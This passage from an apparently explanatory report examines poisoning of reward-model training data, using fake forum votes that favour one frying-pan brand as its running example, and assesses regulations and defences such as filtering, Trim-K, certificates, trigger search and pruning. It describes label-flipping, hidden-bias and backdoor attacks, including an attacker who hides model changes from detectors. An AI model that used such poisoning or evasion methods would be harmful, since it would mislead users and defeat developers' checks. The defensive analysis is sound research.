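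The agencies are much less confident about crawled web pages. They advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. They call filtering malicious data a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods.

They suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poison when there are few poisoned examples. That advice now looks weaker, because five months later Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text did little to stop 250 documents from creating a backdoor. More clean data should still help with a contested question, such as which of two pans is better, if it includes honest comparisons of those pans.

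NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) catalogues attacks and defences but imposes no duties on developers. It lists RLHF among the training stages open to poisoning, because developers may deliberately collect RLHF data from large numbers of people. NIST recommends hashes as a basic check on web downloads and warns that finding poisoned data in a large collection "may be very difficult". It also advises application developers to treat the model as untrusted and limit the harm its outputs can do.

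*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions data poisoning. It requires the technical solutions for high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate the training data. Fake votes meant to change a model seem to fit that description, although the article doesn't mention votes or rewards and leaves the choice of measures open.

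These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems that follow an official European standard are presumed to comply with the matching rules. By October 2026, only one such standard had come out, on quality management.

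An ordinary chatbot that recommends frying pans isn't a high-risk system. The language model behind it falls under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, discusses Article 55, which sets extra requirements for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. These include an adequate level of cybersecurity, but Article 55, unlike Article 15, doesn't name data poisoning. According to the European Parliament timeline, the Commission hasn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and refers developers to a code of practice instead.

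## Can poisoned reward data be detected or made harmless?

If poisoned data gets past their collection rules, developers can still search for it, train in a way that limits its influence, or examine the finished model. Each approach has had some success, but nobody appears to have tested any of them against fake forum votes, and tests of several used only ordinary data with no attacker.

### Why a false label need not look like an error

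Honest people disagree, so a label that looks odd may only reflect unusual taste. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 readers preferred answer A and 30 preferred answer B. If an attacker flips 21 of the labels for A, 49 labels favor A and 51 favor B. The 21 false labels look exactly like the 30 honest labels for B, so a developer who has only the text and the labels sees readers who are almost evenly divided.

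Deleting all 51 comparisons that favour B would remove the poisoned ones, but also those from every honest reader who preferred B. The reward model would then wrongly learn from the remaining 49 that readers always prefer A.

### Filtering with another reward model

Wang and colleagues tried to clean forum data early in their work on WorldPM, because they expected the votes to be noisy. They used an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model to score both answers in each pair, and dropped the pair if the answer with fewer votes scored higher. They then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on the filtered and unfiltered data. The table shows the accuracy of these 7-billion-parameter models on three benchmarks, including RMB, for which GPT-4 supplied most of the judgements.

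| Benchmark | Quora | Quora, filtered | StackExchange | StackExchange, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.0% | 85.4% | 84.4% | 84.9% |
| RM-Bench | 60.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| RMB | 66.1% | 76.1% | 76.7% | 76.3% |

Filtering brought Quora data up to the level of StackExchange data but hardly changed the StackExchange data itself, which Wang and colleagues attribute to that site's stricter quality control. Filtering also made little difference when they used two million StackExchange pairs and two filtering models. The RewardBench score was 85.9% without a filter and between 85.7% and 86.9% with either model or both.

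This experiment tested random errors, which often make a plainly worse answer the winner. A good reward model will detect such errors. An attacker can instead promote a decent answer that recommends a certain pan. The filter's response then depends on which answer it scores higher. The next table applies the filtering rule to the 49 comparisons for A and 51 for B that remain after the attack.

| The filter's own preference | Comparisons kept for A | Comparisons kept for B |
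|---|---|---|
| Always A | 49 | 0 |
| No consistent preference | About 25 | About 25 |
| Always B | 0 | 51 |

A filter with no consistent preference leaves the attacker's narrow majority roughly unchanged, but one that prefers B makes it unanimous. A filter could prefer B if its model had also learned from the same forum after the attack. These results are calculated, and Wang and colleagues did not test a poisoned filter.

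Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the pairs that the filter had rejected. The model trained on the most strongly rejected pairs scored only 15.8% on RewardBench, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing all its choices would give 84.2%, about the same score as a model trained on the accepted pairs. They conclude that developers should treat the apparent noise in forum data as genuine preference.

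The result doesn't establish that, because the filter rejects exactly the pairs whose labels contradict its own preference. The rejected pairs would therefore teach the opposite preference even if every label were random, and they would do so whether the labels came from honest disagreement, careless votes or fake votes. Wang and colleagues' warning that a model trained on filtered data may copy the filter's preferences is better supported.

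### Describing what the data rewards

A developer can also try to find out what a model would learn from a dataset before deciding what to remove. Shi and colleagues used 32 safety-related features inside a reward model both to flip labels and to clean data. To clean the data, they removed the pairs with the lowest safety scores, in which the rejected response often looks safer than the preferred one.

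Removing 4% of the pairs by safety score raised the smaller model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench from 92.3% to 94.2%, and the larger model's from 94.9% to 96.5%. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0% and 94.3%, respectively. Removing 10% by safety score helped less than removing 4%, probably because it also discarded rare borderline cases that the model could learn from.

Shi and colleagues ran this test on ordinary data and did not try the method on data poisoned by their own attack. It might do well there, because flipping a label reverses the sign of a pair's safety score, so the high-scoring pairs they had flipped would drop to the bottom of the ranking. But that would work only because the attack and the defence use the same features. Fake votes for a brand of pan would barely change the safety scores.

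OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature after reading the passages in which it was active. When GPT-4o and human annotators rated the relevance of 500 features to safety, they gave the same rating more than 80% of the time. Even so, a description can mislead. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, yet this feature was more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. It may be active when the subject is harmful, even if the response is a refusal.

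Other projects have produced similar descriptions. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) sorts features by whether they become more or less active when people prefer a response. One feature that becomes more active covers privacy, respect and responsible communication. *SparseRM* (2025) examines the features behind a preference for truthful answers in Google's Gemma 2. One is described as "WRONG, untrue remarks". If a list like this contained an entry about one company's pans, a developer would have a reason to investigate.

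*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts from the choices instead of the model's internal activity. A language model reads pairs of options, lists reasons for choosing either, and condenses those reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as how emotional a film is. The method links each dimension to a direction in the numbers that represent the options. The system can then describe a person's estimated taste in a sentence, which the person can correct. In experiments with about 900 people choosing between films or between responses to moral dilemmas, such corrections could improve predictions of their other choices.

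With 15 dimensions, the method captured about 6% of the variation among chatbot responses, compared with 14% to 17% for films, wines and moral dilemmas. A preference planted in a few dozen of 15 million pairs would be very unlikely to get its own dimension. A developer could run the method on cooking questions alone and might then find that answers recommending one pan usually win, but would still need the forum's voting records to tell whether the pan is good or the votes are fake.

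### Bias without visible traces

Inspecting data can reveal an attack only if the text contains some sign of it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data with almost no such signs. The researchers told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write very short answers to everyday prompts, such as converting a temperature. They removed every answer that mentioned the target or in which GPT-5.1-mini detected any fondness for it. Models trained on the remaining answers still tended to name the target when asked about their favourites. Three models that the researchers added to the main experiments named Reagan in 6%, 74% and 96% of such tests, compared with 0% after training on clean data.

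None of 11 defences that examine or rewrite the data reliably stopped the attack. In one test, Draganov and colleagues told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked, and in another they had a model paraphrase every answer. They also trained a classifier on examples of the poison to sort answers into five categories, one clean and four poisoned. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

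The judge was the same model that the researchers had already used to remove suspicious answers, so a different judge might have found more. Every answer in the main experiments was poisoned, which gave the attacker unusual control. In smaller tests, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect depended on their share rather than their number. Someone who writes a tiny fraction of a forum's answers would therefore probably achieve little this way. The experiment used fine-tuning text, and it is unclear whether the effect carries over to preference pairs.

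### Training that tolerates flipped labels

If developers can't find the false labels, they can try to limit the damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a method called Trim-K. It uses the simplified model of DPO from the section on choosing comparisons, in which each flipped label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount. The length of that shift, called the pair's impact, is the same whichever response the label favours, so developers can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K assumes that the attacker has flipped at most K labels. It removes the K pairs with the highest impact, whether or not their labels were flipped, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest.

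A softer version keeps these pairs but gives the pair at rank r a weight of

e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

where a larger τ brings the weights closer to 1. If K is 3 and τ is 2, the top three pairs get weights of 0.22, 0.37 and 0.61, and all others keep a weight of 1.

The researchers prove a limit on how far the gradient can move from that of clean DPO, whichever K labels the attacker flips. If N is the number of pairs and δ is the highest impact among the pairs that Trim-K keeps, the surviving flips contribute at most

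Kδ / (N − K)

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, K is 50, the top 50 pairs each have an impact of 1, and the others have at most 0.4. After the defence removes the top 50, the remaining flips can shift the average gradient by at most 50 × 0.4 / 950, or about 0.02. Without the defence, 50 flips could shift it by 0.05.

But discarding 50 pairs also shifts the gradient. The researchers' general formula puts this shift at up to 0.07 in the example, which raises the total limit to 0.09, compared with 0.05 without trimming. The limit is higher with trimming for other numbers too, because the formula for the added shift always includes the largest shift that K flips could cause under ordinary DPO. The actual shift from discarding pairs may be far smaller, but this version of the guarantee can't show that trimming helps. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't rank the methods.

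The evidence for Trim-K is therefore experimental. The researchers used 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. The table shows the KL divergence between each trained policy and one trained on clean data, so lower is better. In the second row, all three methods include an extra penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

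| Attack | Without trimming | Trim-K | Softer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the pairs with the highest impact | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Flip pairs chosen to produce a target policy | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The first attack is the easiest possible for Trim-K to counter, because it flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K discards. Trimming reduced the distance by only 9% against the second attack. In further tests with fewer flips, the defence could do more damage than the attack.

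The developer also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards good data. Even a correct guess might not help against a narrow attack. If someone flips 21 pairs about pans in a dataset of 15 million, the 21 pairs with the highest impact will probably be about something else. The guarantee holds only in the simplified model, and the researchers have run only preliminary tests on small neural networks.

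### What a certificate promises

A certificate of robustness is a proven limit on the harm that any attack can do, as long as the attacker stays within stated rules. Suppose 100 people rate an answer from −1 to 1, at most five of the ratings are fake, and the honest ones average 0.4. If all five fake ratings are −1, the overall average is (95 × 0.4 − 5) / 100 = 0.33. If they are all 1, it is 0.43. The attacker cannot move the average outside this range. With ten fake ratings, it could fall to 0.26, so the guarantee depends on no more than five ratings being fake.

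*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates certificates for a stronger attacker, who watches the model learn and chooses each poisoned example accordingly. Each certificate is an upper bound on the model's long-run average loss. Developers can also use it to choose settings such as the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. In image recognition tests with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, none of the attacks the researchers tried pushed the loss above this bound.

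Bose and colleagues applied the same method to reward learning with HelpSteer, a public dataset of chatbot responses with scores for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Poorly chosen settings left the reward model vulnerable, while better ones gave much stronger certificates. But the reward model was very simple: BERT, an older language model, turned each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and the reward was a weighted sum of them. Real reward models are deep networks, which Bose and colleagues leave to future work.

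An average can also hide a narrow attack. If one question in 10,000 is about pans, reversing the model's choice on all of them lowers its overall accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. The method can produce a certificate for a chosen subject, but the developer would have to know which subject to protect.

### Searching a finished model for a trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test whether a defender can find the planted triggers. The defender has the model's parameters and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison.

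The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers added about 24,000 words and word fragments to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found it.

The success rate would probably be lower in practice. Hughes and colleagues included the real trigger in the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger appeared in training. A real defender knows neither the trigger nor its position, and a list of single words would not include a trigger of several words.

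False alarms were common in some models. In one that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the verdict, so the trigger's top ranking was uninformative. In another model, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues could remove most false alarms with a second test, which measures how a candidate changes the link between the prompt and the parameters responsible for a behaviour such as refusing. Triggers weakened this link more than other strings that produced the same behaviour.

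The researchers also tried to remove backdoors by pruning, which deletes parts of a network. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the success rate of attacks on refusals from about 21% to 10%. The models kept roughly three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Pruning didn't work for backdoors that made a model's tone negative. When the researchers removed 90% of the network, the negative tone became more common, even though the model did no better than guessing on knowledge questions. A less destructive remedy, averaging the parameters of two models, worked on the most heavily poisoned AI graders in *BadJudge* but made almost no difference in the test closest to web poisoning.

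### Could these checks find a mild bias?

*ToxScreen* includes one attack without a trigger word. The models speak negatively about a famous businessman whenever he comes up, but otherwise behave normally. The attack succeeded in 55% to 100% of tests, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest in the benchmark because searching for words is useless unless the defender already suspects the target.

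One indirect sign of poisoning was a changed score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Models with a planted opinion or tone scored up to 10 percentage points differently on it, while their other test scores changed little. But measuring that change requires a matching clean model, which the defender in this scenario doesn't have. The attack tested was also far stronger than one that plants a slight preference for one brand.

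Conversational audits might do better, since they don't depend on a trigger. Draganov and colleagues had an AI auditor question their poisoned models, asked the models directly about their favourite things, and had some of them finish a sentence about loyalty. These audits sometimes revealed the attack but did worse when a password activated the bias.

A developer could also look for a mild bias by asking a model to choose between two brands many times. Suppose an unbiased model picks each brand half the time and a poisoned one picks the promoted brand 55% of the time. With 400 questions about each pair of brands, a developer who investigates every result at least five percentage points from 50% would catch the poisoned pair about half the time. If only one of 1,000 pairs is poisoned, the rule would also flag about 50 unpoisoned pairs by chance. Real models would produce many more false alarms,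 because they also learn preferences from honest reviews.

A developer could learn more by training one reward model with the forum's votes and another without them, then comparing their scores for answers that differ only in the brand. This would show which preferences come from the forum, but the developer would still need to find out whether honest readers put them there. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison on poisoned forum data.

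### How the defences compare

A defence that works against a fixed attack may fail once attackers know about it. For example, an attacker who knows a developer uses Trim-K can flip pairs just below the cut-off. Hughes and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the model to keep its internal activity close to the original unless the trigger is present. This hides changes that some detectors look for. Backdoors that changed the model's tone often survived this training, but those that stopped it from refusing mostly failed. An outsider posting on a forum couldn't use this method because it requires control over training.

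| Defence | Attack tested | Test setting | Result | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering with another reward model (Wang and colleagues) | None | Quora and StackExchange votes | Large gain on Quora, little on StackExchange | No attacker |
| Removing pairs with low safety scores (Shi and colleagues) | None | Safety comparisons, small reward models | Gains of less than two points | No attacker |
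| Describing preferences in words (Wojtowicz and colleagues) | None | People's choices of films and moral actions | Corrections could improve predictions | No attacker |
| AI judges, paraphrasing and other data checks (Draganov and colleagues) | Hidden fondness for a target | Fine-tuning text, mostly 100% poisoned | No reliable protection | Yes, by screening the text with the same judge model |
| Trim-K | 30% of labels flipped | Reddit preferences, simplified policy | Distance from the clean policy fell by 88% or 9%, depending on the attack | No, but the guarantee covers any K flips |
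| Certificates (Bose and colleagues) | Poison chosen during training | Images and HelpSteer, linear models | No attack on images exceeded the limit | Yes, by watching the model learn |
| Testing candidate triggers (Hughes and colleagues) | Backdoors from fine-tuning | 28 combinations of model and attack | Trigger ranked first in 14 | No |
| Pruning (Hughes and colleagues) | Backdoors from fine-tuning | Models with 1 to 70 billion parameters | Weakened attacks on refusals, failed on tone | No |
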